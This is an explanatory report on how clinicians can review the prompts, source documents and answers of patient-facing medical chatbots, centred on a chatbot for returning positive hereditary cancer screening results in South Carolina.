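# Expert review of prompts and answers in patient-facing medical language models, with genetic screening results as the main case

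## Genetic screening results, prompts and the points at which experts review them

A patient-facing medical language model writes health information directly to patients, such as an explanation of a test result or an answer to a question about an operation. It writes a new answer each time, so a hospital cannot approve every answer in advance as it would a leaflet. The usual response is expert review, in which doctors, genetic counsellors or other specialists check the model's instructions, a sample of its answers, or each message before it reaches the patient.

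Genetic screening is a hard setting for patient-facing language models because the news can be grave and the details differ from gene to gene. Coen, Del Fiol and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot for the Return of Positive Genetic Screening Results for Hereditary Cancer*, describe a chatbot for people who have just learned from a South Carolina screening programme that they carry an inherited risk of cancer. Eight experts rated its answers for two invented patients, and no real patient took part. In other areas of medicine, real patients have used language-model systems to ask questions about cataract surgery and, under a clinician's supervision, to give their medical histories. They have also received comments on test results and replies to their messages that were drafted by language models.

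### Screening people who have no symptoms

Doctors usually order a genetic test for a reason, such as a cancer at a young age or several cancers in one family. Population genomic screening offers the test even to people with no known risk factors, as UIC's *What If Family History Didn’t Dictate Genetic Screenings?* explains. It tests for a small number of conditions where early action helps. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention prioritises three: hereditary breast and ovarian cancer syndrome; Lynch syndrome, which MUSC Health (2024) describes as the most common cause of hereditary colorectal cancer; and familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited condition that causes very high cholesterol and can lead to early heart disease.

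The Medical University of South Carolina (MUSC) launched the state's programme, In Our DNA SC, in November 2021 with Helix, a Californian genomics company, and plans to test 100,000 people for free. The programme's principal investigator, the cardiologist Daniel Judge, told MUSC Health (2023) that this is about 2% of the state's population. When Coen and colleagues did their analysis, the programme had recruited 59,352 people and returned 33,142 results. It had found 265 people with hereditary breast and ovarian cancer syndrome, 132 with Lynch syndrome and 191 with familial hypercholesterolaemia, a total of 588 positive findings, or about one for every 56 results.

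*Geographic and Social Equity in Population-Wide Genomic Screening* (Sonawane, Judge and colleagues, 2026) gives a later count. By 23 July 2025 the programme had enrolled 82,420 people and screened 50,897, with 800 positive findings (362, 179 and 259 for the three conditions in the same order), or about one for every 63 people screened. Across all the programmes in Helix's research network, the rate is about one in 75, according to Biz New Orleans' *LCMC Health Offers Genetic Screening to 100,000 Adults*. One possible reason for the gap is that people with a family history of cancer or heart disease may be more likely to sign up, a bias that Sonawane and colleagues acknowledge in their own data. Either way, 100,000 completed tests would produce between 1,300 and 1,800 positive findings, each needing an explanation. LCMC Health, a Louisiana hospital group, expects to start enrolling for its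 own 100,000 free tests in early 2027.

### What a positive result means, and who explains it

Everyone has a BRCA1 gene and an MLH1 gene. A "positive" result means the laboratory found a pathogenic variant, which is a change in the gene known to raise the risk of a disease, or a change likely to do so. A pathogenic variant in BRCA1 mainly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. One in MLH1 means the person has Lynch syndrome. People with this syndrome are more likely to get colorectal cancer and tend to get it younger.

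A positive result is not a diagnosis of cancer, and a carrier may never develop the disease. A person with a negative result can still develop it, because most cancers do not come from the handful of genes on the test. Matt Thomas, a genetic counsellor at UVA Health, makes the same point about heart disease in Drummond's *Who Should Get Genetic Testing for Inherited Heart Disease?*, saying that having the genes for a disorder is different from having the disorder. A positive result does change a person's care. The In Our DNA SC programme directs people with Lynch syndrome towards colonoscopy, people with BRCA variants towards breast imaging, and people with familial hypercholesterolaemia towards treatment.

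The meaning of a result also depends on who gets it, as the two invented patients show. Anna is 34, has no family history of cancer and joined out of curiosity. Her BRCA1 result comes as a shock, and she wants to know what to do next. Josh is 56 and has already had colorectal cancer, so he cannot see why an MLH1 result should matter to him. It matters because Lynch syndrome bears on his risk of another cancer and on his relatives' risks. A correct paragraph about MLH1 that assumed a healthy reader would not answer his question.

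Genetic counsellors, health professionals trained in both genetics and talking to patients, explain genetic screening results. Charly Harris, a counsellor at MUSC's cancer centre, told MUSC Health that counsellors have typically seen people with a personal or family history of cancer. They use that history to judge whether a test makes sense, then explain how cancer can pass down through a family and what the tests can and cannot identify. After a positive result, the counsellor goes over the finding and the follow-up care. Many of the patients who reach counsellors through population screening, like Anna, have no reason to expect bad news.

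There are too few genetic counsellors to meet demand. In *Metrics Used for the Evaluation of Chatbots Providing Cancer Genetic Risk Assessment*, Scalia, Laprise and colleagues (2026) argue that new cancer genes have been discovered faster than people have been trained to explain them. Chatbots are one proposed remedy. Kimberly Kaphingst, a co-author of the South Carolina chatbot paper, told OncologyLive (2025) that the idea behind an earlier trial, BRIDGE, was to let a chatbot do routine education and save counsellors' time for "the complicated results, the pathogenic findings". The South Carolina chatbot handles positive results, which BRIDGE meant to leave to counsellors. Coen and colleagues defend this use by arguing that population screening results are among the least complex that patients receive, because the conditions are well defined and the first message concerns a raised risk.

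People still do that job in South Carolina. Negative results appear automatically in the patient portal, the website where patients see their medical records, about 8 to 12 weeks after the sample is collected. Sonawane and colleagues report that study staff contact participants with positive results, send a certified letter to those they cannot reach, and offer a free appointment with a counsellor. Their account does not mention a chatbot. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published report of patients using the chatbot that Coen and colleagues built.

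### What patients do otherwise

Many patients read their results alone. A US federal rule against withholding health information has pushed clinics towards releasing results in the patient portal immediately. One clinic let its hereditary cancer patients choose between immediate release and hearing from a clinician first. *Patient experiences with hereditary cancer genetic test result release* found no significant difference in understanding between the two groups, and about nine in ten patients in each correctly identified what kind of result they had. But of the 61 people who chose immediate release, 43 had spoken to a genetic counsellor before they answered the survey, so the comparison provides little evidence about patients who read a result and never talk to anyone.

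Others ask a consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), and 20% reported using chatbots to help understand lab results and 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that a similar share, 19%, had used AI in the past year to explain tests, lab results or diagnoses. It also found that about 13% of the public has uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes, to get a more personal answer. In the Pew survey, 47% of those who use chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful, and only 5% found it of little or no help. These ratings measure satisfaction rather than accuracy, and patients may be satisfied with a wrong answer if they cannot tell that it is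 wrong.

No one at the patient's clinic reads these exchanges. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, does not cover what people share with chatbot companies, according to AP's *What to know before asking an AI chatbot for health advice*. A hospital's reviewed chatbot therefore competes with both the counsellor and an unreviewed chatbot that many patients already have on their phones.

### Fixed text, prompts and retrieval

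The older kind of chatbot is rule-based. The patient picks from a menu and receives only prewritten text. Most of the chatbots that patients have used in cancer genetics work roughly this way. In the BRIDGE trial (2020 to 2023), patients who met the criteria for a cancer genetics evaluation completed education and testing at equivalent rates with a chatbot and with standard care. Rule-based chatbots are consistent, but patients who tested them wanted to ask questions in their own words.

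A language model can take such questions. It is a system trained on text that writes a reply to the text it is given, and models of the GPT family do so by predicting each next word from the words before it, as Changalidis, Barbitoff and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review on the Generative AI Applications in Human Medical Genomics*, explain. Nothing in that procedure guarantees that the reply is true. Developers steer the model in two ways that matter for expert review:

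- The prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives before the patient's question. It covers the model's role, what to talk about, the style and the limits.
- Retrieval means looking up passages in chosen documents and giving them to the model along with the question. The documents, or approved answers, form the knowledge base. The technical name is retrieval-augmented generation.

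Editing a prompt or a source document changes only the text given to the model, so a genetic counsellor who has never written code can still correct the prompt or delete a wrong paragraph from the document. A hybrid chatbot uses fixed text for some content and a language model for open questions.

### One question passing through a prompt pipeline

Suppose a woman with a positive BRCA1 result asks, "What does my BRCA1 result mean for my children?" The prompt pipeline is the chain from the source documents and the prompt to the answer she reads, including every check along the way.

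First, the software combines the patient's question with the prompt. In the South Carolina chatbot, the prompt described the patients and the questions they might ask, and told the model to use fifth-grade vocabulary, keep answers short and give no medical advice. Next, retrieval searches the knowledge base for passages that match the question, ideally one on how BRCA1 variants pass from parent to child and one on testing for relatives. The model then receives the prompt, passages and question as one text and writes a reply. If the pipeline includes a check, a person or a program reviews the reply before the patient reads it.

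A good reply rests on basic genetics. She has two copies of the gene, one of them with the variant, and passes one copy to each child, so each child has a one-in-two chance of inheriting the variant. Sons and daughters can both inherit it. Inheriting it raises a child's risk of cancer but doesn't mean the child has cancer. A genetic counsellor can advise on whether and when her children should be tested.

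Errors can enter at any step. The search may return an outdated page or a passage about a different condition, such as Lynch syndrome. The prompt's ban on medical advice may be so broad that the model declines a question it ought to answer. Even with the right passages, the model may misstate a one-in-two chance of inheriting the variant as a one-in-two chance of getting cancer, in a reply that is otherwise kind, clear and well organised. The question is also vaguer than it looks, because she may have a grown daughter, a five-year-old, or no children yet and a decision to make about having them.

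### The four points of expert review

Experts can enter this chain at four points, and the amount that the patient has already read differs at each.

| Point of review | What the expert sees | When | What the patient has read by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The prompt, the source documents and a sample of answers to test questions | Before any patient uses the system | Nothing |
| Before sending | The draft written for one patient, with the message or result it responds to | After the model writes, before the patient receives anything | Nothing from the model, though perhaps the bare result in the portal |
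| After answering | A real question and the answer already delivered | Later, once an expert is free | The whole answer, unchecked |
| Live supervision | The conversation as it happens | During the conversation | Everything up to the moment the clinician steps in |

Reviewers before launch would catch the garbled reply about the children only if a test question happened to provoke it. They can fix a fault in the prompt or a document once for every future patient, but they never read what this particular woman receives. Test questions also tend to be tidier than real ones. AP describes an Oxford University study with about 1,300 participants in which chatbots identified the condition in 95% of medical scenarios when given the full written description. But people who used the chatbots on the same kind of problem made no better decisions than people who searched online or relied on their own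 judgment. The participants left out information the chatbot needed and had trouble telling good advice from bad in its replies. The study dates from 2024, and newer models may be better at drawing out missing information, but it is still a reason for caution about any chatbot that experts have judged only on prepared cases, including the South Carolina one.

In review before sending, a clinician reads the exact text drafted for a particular patient. Drafted result comments and portal replies are checked this way. Genetics services do something similar without a language model. In the trial protocol *A Randomized Hybrid Type I Effectiveness-Implementation Study of an eHealth Delivery Alternative*, a genetic counsellor and a researcher both check each result for accuracy before the patient can open it on a website. Review before sending adds delay and takes staff time, and its reliability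 depends on how carefully the clinician reads.

When experts review answers after the patient has received them, as with the cataract surgery chatbot, the patient doesn't have to wait for an answer, but she may tell her daughter a wrong figure before the correction arrives. Live supervision, as in the supervised history-taking system, shortens the delay before a correction to seconds, but it occupies a clinician for the whole of every conversation, and the clinician has to notice errors while the chat is moving.

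A pipeline can use several of these review points at once, and a hybrid chatbot changes what the first, review before launch, can cover. Experts who review fixed text before launch have read all of it before any patient does. A counsellor can therefore check the one-in-two figure once if it is in a scripted paragraph about inheritance, but will have seen only a sample of the answers if the model writes the figure anew for each patient.

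## Deciding what the model may answer and what stays scripted

Before writing prompts for a hybrid chatbot, the team has to decide which content will be fixed text, which content the model will write, and which questions will go to a person. That decision depends partly on how much human contact a particular result requires.

### How much human contact a result needs

ClinGen, a consortium funded by the US National Institutes of Health, has a working group called CADRe that advises clinicians on consent and on telling patients their genetic results. Coen and colleagues take five considerations from its advice:

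- the complexity of the test
- the complexity of the situation in which the patient had it
- what a genetic diagnosis would mean for the patient and the family
- any evidence that the news could cause psychological harm
- whether good, patient-friendly materials exist

They argue that, by these standards, a positive screening result needs less initial communication than a complex clinical result, partly because participants have usually consented through a research programme.

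The working group's recommendations support only part of this argument. *Application of a framework to guide genetic testing communication across clinical indications* (Hallquist, Tricou and colleagues, 2021) describes how the group's 18 members, who were genetic counsellors, physician geneticists and bioethicists, chose between three levels of conversation. The longest is traditional genetic counselling, which a clinician with genetics expertise provides. A targeted discussion is shorter and a brief communication shorter still, and any clinician who knows the material can handle either. All three can take place in person, by phone, by video or through a web portal.

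The group made recommendations for 478 combinations of a condition or test with a reason for testing. It chose a targeted discussion for 238 of them and traditional counselling for 120. The reason for testing predicted the recommendation better than the gene did, although the members had expected the gene to matter most.

For most positive results, the group recommended a brief disclosure by the clinician who ordered the test, followed by traditional counselling. It made exceptions for patients whose doctors had already diagnosed the condition and for three conditions it considered less complex, including familial hypercholesterolaemia, which mainly affects one organ system and has a well-understood treatment. BRCA1 and Lynch syndrome, which make up about two-thirds of South Carolina's positive findings, are not among the three. A short first message therefore fits the group's advice, but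 for these two conditions a full counselling session should follow.

### An unexpected BRCA1 result

The argument for less contact is harder to make for Anna, the invented 34-year-old with no family history of cancer. CADRe considered four reasons for testing: confirming a diagnosis, the patient's own medical history, the family's history, and a known variant in a relative. None of these applies to Anna, who is healthy and signed up after seeing a digital advertisement.

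The closest comparison is probably a healthy relative of a known carrier, who knows which variant the laboratory is looking for and may have watched a parent go through treatment. CADRe still recommended traditional counselling for these relatives after a positive result, so it is hard to see why Anna, who had no warning, should need less.

Two of the five considerations favour a light first contact in her case, since BRCA1 is a well-studied gene with plenty of good written material about it. The other three don't, because her result also affects her relatives, the scenario describes her as shocked, and she had taken a 23andMe consumer test that reported nothing concerning. Someone has to explain why the two tests seem to disagree.

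A chatbot could therefore reasonably deliver Anna's brief disclosure, but it should not replace the counselling that follows. Hallquist and colleagues describe their levels as starting points and expect clinicians to refer a patient to a counsellor if they are worried about how she will react. But when a patient opens the result alone on her phone, no clinician is there to judge whether she needs that referral.

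The recommendations are based on expert consensus, and nobody had tested them in practice when Hallquist and colleagues published them. When the members re-examined 22 recommendations that departed from the general pattern, they tended towards caution, raising the level of contact in 14 and lowering it in four.

A trial of ways to disclose Alzheimer's risk gives some evidence on what happens when people receive worrying genetic news without a counsellor. UA.News' *Online Alzheimer’s risk disclosure matched telemedicine in US trial*, a second-hand account, describes 651 people aged 60 to 80 who had taken an APOE gene test. The researchers assigned 435 to a digital platform, by website or text-message chat, and 216 to a video or phone session with a genetic counsellor. The digital format was not inferior on the main outcomes, which covered knowledge, anxiety and distress. People in the digital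 group reported negative reactions slightly more often in the first week, but the difference did not last.

Six weeks later, though, 14% of the digital group misremembered their result, compared with 6% of those who had spoken to a counsellor. Only two people in the digital group had asked for a counsellor, so a low number of requests for help does not show that everyone has understood. The trial also excluded people with pronounced depressive symptoms, and its participants had volunteered to learn about their Alzheimer's risk. Anna also volunteered, but out of general curiosity about her health.

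Large programmes have often relied on staff to communicate the more serious results. The eMERGE network, a US research consortium, returned genomic risk results to 23,840 people. Those at lower risk received them passively, while staff actively contacted those at higher risk. In Our DNA SC similarly posts negative results in the portal and has staff deliver positive ones. A chatbot for positive results would automate part of the work these programmes leave to staff.

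### What scripted chatbots have shown

The largest piece of evidence comes from BRIDGE, which tested a scripted chatbot before genetic testing rather than after it. *Uptake of Cancer Genetic Services for Chatbot vs Standard-of-Care Delivery Models* (Kaphingst, Kohlmann and colleagues, 2024) reports on 3,073 primary care patients in Utah and New York. None had had cancer, apart from some skin cancers, but their family histories qualified them for testing. Software called GARDE found them from the family histories in their health records.

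In the BRIDGE trial, researchers randomly assigned patients to two groups. One group received a portal message inviting them to book an appointment with a genetic counsellor. The other received a link to a chatbot that covered what a counsellor would normally explain at that appointment. Trial coordinators, genetic counsellors and communication specialists wrote the chatbot's script, according to *Social vulnerability and genetic service utilization among unaffected BRIDGE trial patients*.

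The chat opened with a video from the site's lead genetic counsellor and then took patients through a core set of information. Patients could choose extra topics or type their own question. The team had written replies to the questions it expected, and the system emailed other questions to the counselling team. The system also saved each patient's interactions in the health record, where a clinician could read them.

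| Step | Chatbot group (1,554 patients) | Standard care (1,519 patients) | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began education or booked the appointment | 31.0% | 29.2% | 1.7 (−1.5 to 5.0) |
| Completed education or the appointment | 25.7% | 23.8% | 2.0 (−1.1 to 5.0) |
| Ordered a genetic test | 15.0% | 18.1% | −3.1 (−5.7 to −0.5) |
| Completed a genetic test | 12.3% | 13.6% | −1.3 (−3.7 to 1.1) |

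In an equivalence trial, researchers decide in advance how large a difference they will accept. Here the margin was 11 percentage points for completing the education and 5 for completing a test. Both confidence intervals fall inside their margins, so the chatbot met the criterion for equivalence on both outcomes.

The 5-point margin is generous when only 13.6% of the comparison group completed a test, because the chatbot group's rate could be more than a third lower and still count as equivalent. At the New York site alone, the interval for completed tests ran from −5.6 to 0.7, which is too wide to establish equivalence. Fewer chatbot patients ordered a test, although those who did were more likely to complete it (82% against 75%). Most people in both groups never completed the first step, so the chatbot did little to get more patients to respond.

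BRIDGE measured whether patients completed each step, which does not show how well they understood what they read. The chatbot also did not deliver any results. According to ecancer, standard care has one appointment before the test and another to go over the results, and the chatbot replaced only the first.

AYA-RISE is more like the South Carolina chatbot because it explains cancer risk itself. It is a chatbot and portal for people aged 12 to 24 with inherited cancer syndromes. Kamihara and colleagues developed it with young patients, their families and clinicians, and wrote content for nine syndromes. In their pilot study, the share of participants who correctly reported their lifetime cancer risk rose from 20% to 90%, but the share who knew their risk by age 30 rose only from 40% to 60%. Distress scores did not change significantly.

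These participants also attended a cancer risk clinic, so the pilot cannot show how much they learned from the chatbot and how much from the clinician. A randomised comparison is better suited to that question. BiotechHunter's *Intervention For AYAS With Cancer Risk Syndromes*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists 115 participants and a standard genetic counselling visit as the comparison. The entry includes a statement to participants that real people wrote the chatbot's text.

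BRIDGE and AYA-RISE show that patients will use a chatbot for genetic information, and BRIDGE also shows that replacing the first appointment with a script did not greatly reduce testing. Neither study tests a language model's answers, so neither shows whether a model would answer an unexpected question correctly.

Other projects have also kept clinicians involved. UI Health Care lists a trial for cancer patients and survivors aged 18 to 39 in which a chatbot answers questions and sends reminders while patients wait, but a genetic counsellor gives them their results by telehealth. In western Norway, clinicians invited 335 people with newly diagnosed breast or ovarian cancer to use a chatbot called Rosa. *Patients' and healthcare professionals' experiences with implementing the Rosa chatbot* describes Rosa as an addition to the usual spoken and written information.

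### Two hybrid designs for South Carolina

Coen and colleagues propose two ways to combine their language model with an existing rule-based chatbot, Genetic Risk Assessment for Cancer Education.

In the first design, the patient reads a short scripted section on one topic and can then ask the model open questions about that topic. The suggested topics are the screening programme, the positive result, recommended cancer screening, the impact on the family, and next steps. The second design puts all the scripted content first. The chatbot introduces the programme, gives the result, explains what it means for long-term care and encourages the patient to take the next step. The patient can then ask the model open questions on any of these subjects.

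The first design gives the model a narrower job at each point. A prompt for questions about relatives can be short, and experts can test it with questions on that topic. But each topic may need its own prompt, and Coen and colleagues think different genes may need different prompts as well. Five topics for each of three conditions would make fifteen prompts to write and check. Patients also change topics. Someone reading about colonoscopies may ask about her daughter, and the colonoscopy prompt has to handle that question too.

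The second design needs only one open-question prompt, but that prompt has to cover everything. The design's main advantage is that patients read the essential facts before the model writes anything, but some will leave before they can ask a question. In BRIDGE, 481 patients opened the chat and 400 finished it, so about one in six dropped out. The BRIDGE patients were learning about a test they might take. Someone who has just read that she carries a BRCA1 variant may be even less willing to read an overview of the programme before asking what the result means for her.

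For Anna, a mixture might work better than either design. On the first screen, the script would give the result and explain how to reach a counsellor. Open questions would follow immediately, and the remaining scripted topics could come afterwards, in whatever order she chose.

BRIDGE emailed questions that nobody had anticipated to a counsellor, whereas both South Carolina designs would give them to the model. Patients would get answers much sooner, but these are the questions that experts are least likely to have tested.

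GARDE-Chat, a chatbot platform related to the GARDE software in BRIDGE, supports both scripted and model-written content. A team could start with mostly scripted text and let the model answer more topics as the team gained confidence in its answers.

### Sorting ten questions after an MLH1 result

The table sorts ten questions that a man like Josh, who has already had colorectal cancer, might ask just after reading that he has Lynch syndrome. Another team could reasonably sort one or two of them differently.

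| Question | Who answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does this result mean I have cancer now? | Script | Every patient needs the same basic point, that the result shows a raised risk and cannot diagnose cancer. |
| Can my children inherit this? | Script | The one-in-two chance for each child is a standard fact, and a small slip in wording can change its meaning. |
| What will the counselling appointment cost me? | Script | The programme knows the answer, and it does not depend on the patient's history. |
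| How often do people with Lynch syndrome need a colonoscopy? | Script | A clinician can check the recommended interval once, and the text can send him to his doctor for his own schedule. |
| I've already had colorectal cancer. Why does this matter? | Model | The answer has to connect approved facts about future cancers and relatives to what he has just said. |
| How do I tell my brother about this? | Model | He needs help with wording, and many different answers would be acceptable. |
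| How can I keep up with new research on MLH1? | Model | The model can suggest sources from an approved list and adapt them to what he wants to know. |
| Should I have surgery to lower my risk? | Counsellor | The decision depends on his medical history and preferences, and the counsellor can bring in a surgeon. |
| My wife has Lynch syndrome too. What does that mean for our children? | Counsellor | The usual one-in-two figure no longer describes the children's risk, and the details depend on both parents' variants. |
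| I haven't slept since I read this. What if it comes back? | Counsellor | He is asking about his risk, but he also needs someone to find out how he is coping. |

The question about cost shows why programme facts suit a script. When Coen and colleagues asked their chatbot a similar question, it replied that the cost of genetic screening "can vary widely" and depends on insurance. In Our DNA SC charges for neither the screening nor the counselling appointment it offers after a positive result, and a fixed sentence saying so would have been shorter and correct. The model gave its generic answer even though it had the programme's own frequently asked questions among its documents, which fits the low score experts gave it for programme accuracy.

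Model-written answers need limits too. The model can explain in general terms why the result still matters to Josh, but if he asks for his own chance of a second cancer, the counsellor should answer.

The sorting works only if the software correctly identifies the patient's question. The two questions about children look almost the same, and a program that matched them on the word "children" would send both to the one-in-two script. The script could avoid this mistake by asking whether the other parent also has a genetic result before giving the figure. Experts reviewing the chatbot would have to check this routing as well as the text.

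Questions in the counsellor's column must reach a counsellor. The South Carolina prompt instructs the model to turn away questions unrelated to genetic testing or to getting a first counselling appointment, and a message about sleepless nights might trigger that refusal. Giving the patient a phone number would be better, but he would still have to make the call while frightened. Only eight patients who started the BRIDGE chat asked to meet a counsellor, so it seems safer for the system to forward the patient's question to a counsellor automatically and for the counsellor to call him.

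## Writing the prompt and its source material with clinicians

To build the model-written part of their chatbot, Coen and colleagues gave the model documents to consult, collected questions that patients might ask, then wrote a prompt and revised it until they were satisfied with the answers.

The South Carolina team writes that it "trained" the chatbot. In machine learning, training usually means adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. The team instead gave instructions and files to a model that OpenAI had already trained, and a genetic counsellor can read and correct those instructions and files. Coen, Del Fiol and colleagues (2024) used the more accurate word "developed" in an earlier version of the paper, a preprint with almost the same title.

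The team chose GPT-4-Turbo-Preview because earlier research had found GPT-4 better than GPT-3.5 at answering genetics questions. They worked in OpenAI's Playground, a website where developers try out a model before building an application with it. The model is now several generations old, so its answers are weak evidence of what a current model would write. The team's method is still relevant because a newer model also needs a prompt and source documents.

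### Choosing the source documents

The Playground had a function called File Search, which retrieved material from uploaded files when someone asked a question. The team uploaded three sets of documents:

- descriptions and frequently asked questions from the screening programme's website
- the standard scripts that MUSC's genetic counsellors use with patients
- counselling scripts from Genome Medical, a company that provides genetic counselling by phone

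The counselling scripts brought clinical experience into the chatbot, but they were written for counsellors to use in conversation. A counsellor can skip a paragraph, ask what the patient already knows, or stop when the patient starts to cry. Retrieval gives the model a passage without that judgment, so a clinician should reread the scripts with this use in mind.

Scripts from another organisation can also introduce the wrong practical details. Genome Medical tells referring clinicians on its *Welcome Providers* page that insurance may cover an appointment and that the self-pay price is $250. In Our DNA SC offers the first counselling appointment free after a positive result. If the Genome Medical scripts mention payment, the model could answer a patient's question about cost with the wrong organisation's terms. Coen and colleagues do not say whether they removed such passages. A team could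 delete them before uploading the files, or instruct the model to take facts about the programme only from the programme's own documents.

Even a programme's own documents need checking. A November 2025 copy of MUSC Health's frequently asked questions (FAQs) lists a cholesterol gene as "LPLRAP1", while the programme's main page has the correct name, LDLRAP1. The misprint is unlikely to harm a patient, but a model could repeat it to someone who then searches for the gene and finds nothing. Most of those FAQs are also for people deciding whether to join, with sections on consent, saliva samples and privacy, and someone who has just received a positive result needs other information.

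Coen and colleagues report that the chatbot's replies improved after they added the documents, but they give no figures, and the statement does not appear in the preprint. A more convincing test would be to run the same questions with and without each set of documents and have a counsellor compare the answers blind. That would also show whether the Genome Medical scripts helped.

### Building and splitting the question bank

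The team collected 27 questions from expert suggestions and from interviews that the programme had held with patients to improve its service. Patients therefore influenced what the team asked the chatbot, although no patient judged its answers.

The team randomly chose 13 questions for developing the prompt and set aside the other 14 to evaluate it. If developers revise a prompt until the model answers a set of questions well, those answers show little about how it will handle new questions, so questions that played no part in the revisions give a fairer test.

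It is unclear whether Coen and colleagues held back the 14 questions while revising the prompt. They write that they judged the prompt by the "quality of responses to the test questions". They may have meant the 13 development questions, but they call those "training questions" elsewhere, and an appendix to the journal article is titled "Training and test questions", which suggests that the test questions were the other 14. If the team looked at answers to those 14 while revising, the experts' ratings would probably be too favourable.

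A random split prevents developers from saving the easy questions for the evaluation, but with only 27 questions it can divide topics unevenly. If the bank contained two questions about relatives, there would be about a one-in-four chance that both landed in the evaluation half. The team would then write the prompt without seeing an answer about relatives. Splitting the questions at random within each topic would avoid most of this problem.

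Fourteen questions are also too few to rule out common errors. A chatbot that answered 14 new questions without a mistake, drawn at random from everything patients ask, could still have a true error rate as high as about 19%, at the 95% confidence level. With 30 questions, that upper limit would be about 10%. Coen and colleagues acknowledge that other projects have used more than 30.

They also recommend adding adversarial examples, meaning questions designed to make the model fail, during both development and testing. For a genetic screening chatbot, one might be "My doctor can't see me until March, so just tell me whether I should have my ovaries removed." A frightened patient with no appointment may well write like this without being hostile, and the interviews with patients may not have produced such questions.

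### Drafting and revising the prompt

The team used OpenAI's assistants to write the first draft of the prompt. They pasted the draft into the Playground as the assistant's instructions, sent the assistant the 13 development questions, and read the answers. They then revised the prompt and repeated the test until what they call "our internal team" considered the answers accurate, clear and appropriate.

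A machine-written first draft saves time, but it can lead a team to skip decisions it should make itself. A fluent draft might include "do not provide medical advice" because instructions to health chatbots commonly do. The clinicians then have to ask what that sentence would stop the chatbot from telling a patient. Coen and colleagues do not report which parts of the final prompt came from the first draft.

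They published the final prompt as an appendix and described its main instructions in the article. The table shows what each instruction does and what a clinician might check before approving it.

| Part of the prompt | What the team wrote | What a clinician might check |
|---|---|---|
| Patient context | Patients have had genetic testing through MUSC's programme and are receiving their results digitally | Does this suit both a healthy carrier and someone who has already had cancer? |
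| Expected questions | Topics range from a patient's own chance of developing cancer to insurance | Is there an approved way to answer each one? |
| Reading level | Address adults, but use fifth-grade vocabulary | Do the simpler words keep the medical meaning? |
| Format | Be clear, direct and concise, preferably with bullet points | Do bullet points suit a patient who is frightened? |
| Limit on advice | Give no medical advice of any kind | Does the ban also cover standard screening recommendations? |
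| Fixed refusal | Use one set sentence for questions outside the limits | Which questions trigger it, and what can the patient do next? |

Some of these instructions conflict. The team told the model that patients might ask about their own probability of developing cancer, but also told it not to give medical advice. A personal risk estimate depends on age, sex, family history and earlier illness, so giving one comes close to medical advice. The model could reasonably give a range for all carriers, refuse, or try to estimate the patient's own risk. A counsellor should choose between these when writing the prompt, or the model may choose differently from one patient to the next.

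The refusal sentence is also misleading for some questions. It begins, "I am unable to answer questions unrelated to genetic testing", and makes an exception for help in getting to a first counselling appointment. Suppose a woman with a BRCA1 variant asks whether she should have her ovaries removed. Because the prompt bans medical advice, the model should reply with the refusal sentence, which would wrongly suggest that her question is unrelated to her genetic test. For questions that need a doctor, the prompt could instead have the model say that this is a decision to make with a doctor and give a number to call.

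The sentence is also hard to read. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade needed to understand a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The refusal has 22 words and 39 syllables, which gives a score of about 14, or second-year university level. One sentence is a small sample, and the team asked only for fifth-grade vocabulary, which is less strict than a fifth-grade score. Still, "I can't help with that question" would have been easier to read. A team can run this formula on every answer with little effort, so counsellors can focus on checking whether the simpler wording is still true.

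### The answer about MLH1 and colonoscopies

Coen and colleagues print three answers in full. One of them, to a question about recommended treatment or preventive care, mentions an MLH1 mutation, so it probably belongs to Josh's case.

The chatbot wrote that people with an MLH1 mutation should start colonoscopies younger than other people and have them more often, "usually every 1 to 2 years". It also mentioned physical exams, diet, exercise, smoking, family planning and preventive surgery. The team had banned medical advice of any kind, but the model in effect applied the ban only to personal advice. The second sentence of its answer begins "While I can't give personal medical advice" and then introduces general recommendations.

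That narrower rule is probably better for patients. Someone with Lynch syndrome needs to know that frequent colonoscopies are part of the usual care, and a chatbot that refused to mention them would be of little use. The team wanted the model to cover screening recommendations too. But the prompt, as quoted, does not distinguish general from personal advice, so that distinction was left to the model. A clearer instruction might read: "You may state the screening recommendations in the approved documents for the patient's gene. Do not tell a patient when to have a test or whether to have surgery."

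Even then, someone would have to check the interval. Coen and colleagues do not say whether it came from the uploaded files or the model's original training. A reviewer would need to see the retrieved passages to tell where "every 1 to 2 years" in an answer came from. The preprint's table of planned content shows a safer arrangement, in which the screening recommendations for each mutation are scripted and the model supplies only additional examples.

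The answer also fits Josh poorly. Coen and colleagues write that the prompt instructed the model to expect a patient's case as input, so the model should have had his history. Josh is 56 and has had colorectal cancer, yet the answer said that colonoscopies start at a younger age and suggested that he discuss family planning. It did not mention his cancer or explain why the result matters now, which is the question that bothers him most. The answer might pass a sentence-by-sentence check for factual accuracy and still leave Josh confused.

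The answer was supposed to be concise, but it runs to about 250 words and directs the reader to a counsellor, doctor or clinic seven times. Repeated referrals like these may protect the hospital, but they make the useful facts harder to find. A counsellor editing the answer would probably keep the last referral, which includes the name and phone number of MUSC's hereditary cancer clinic, and delete most of the others.

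### The answer about cost

The chatbot's generic reply about cost is roughly 200 words long and advises the patient to contact an insurance company and ask the counselling service about payment options.

The reply did not mention the free test and free first appointment, which the programme was offering well before the team wrote its prompt. MUSC's *Resources for uninsured participants* (2022) offers free counselling to everyone found to have one of the three conditions. *Use of a multi-phased approach to identify and address facilitators and barriers*, an article on the programme's early years, describes the same offer. The patient or an insurer pays only for later care.

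There are several possible reasons for the chatbot's mistake:

- The copy of the programme's questions that the team uploaded may not have mentioned the free appointment.
- File Search may have missed the relevant passage, or may not have searched at all.
- It may have retrieved a passage about fees from the Genome Medical scripts.
- The model may have had the right passage and still written the kind of cautious answer that is common on health websites.

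Each reason calls for a different repair. If a fact is missing, the team has to edit the documents, whereas a failed search might require rewriting a heading or splitting a long page. If the model had the right passage but did not use it, the team could add a direct instruction to the prompt. The team has to record which passages the software retrieved for each answer, because a reviewer who sees only the answer can tell that it is wrong but has to guess why.

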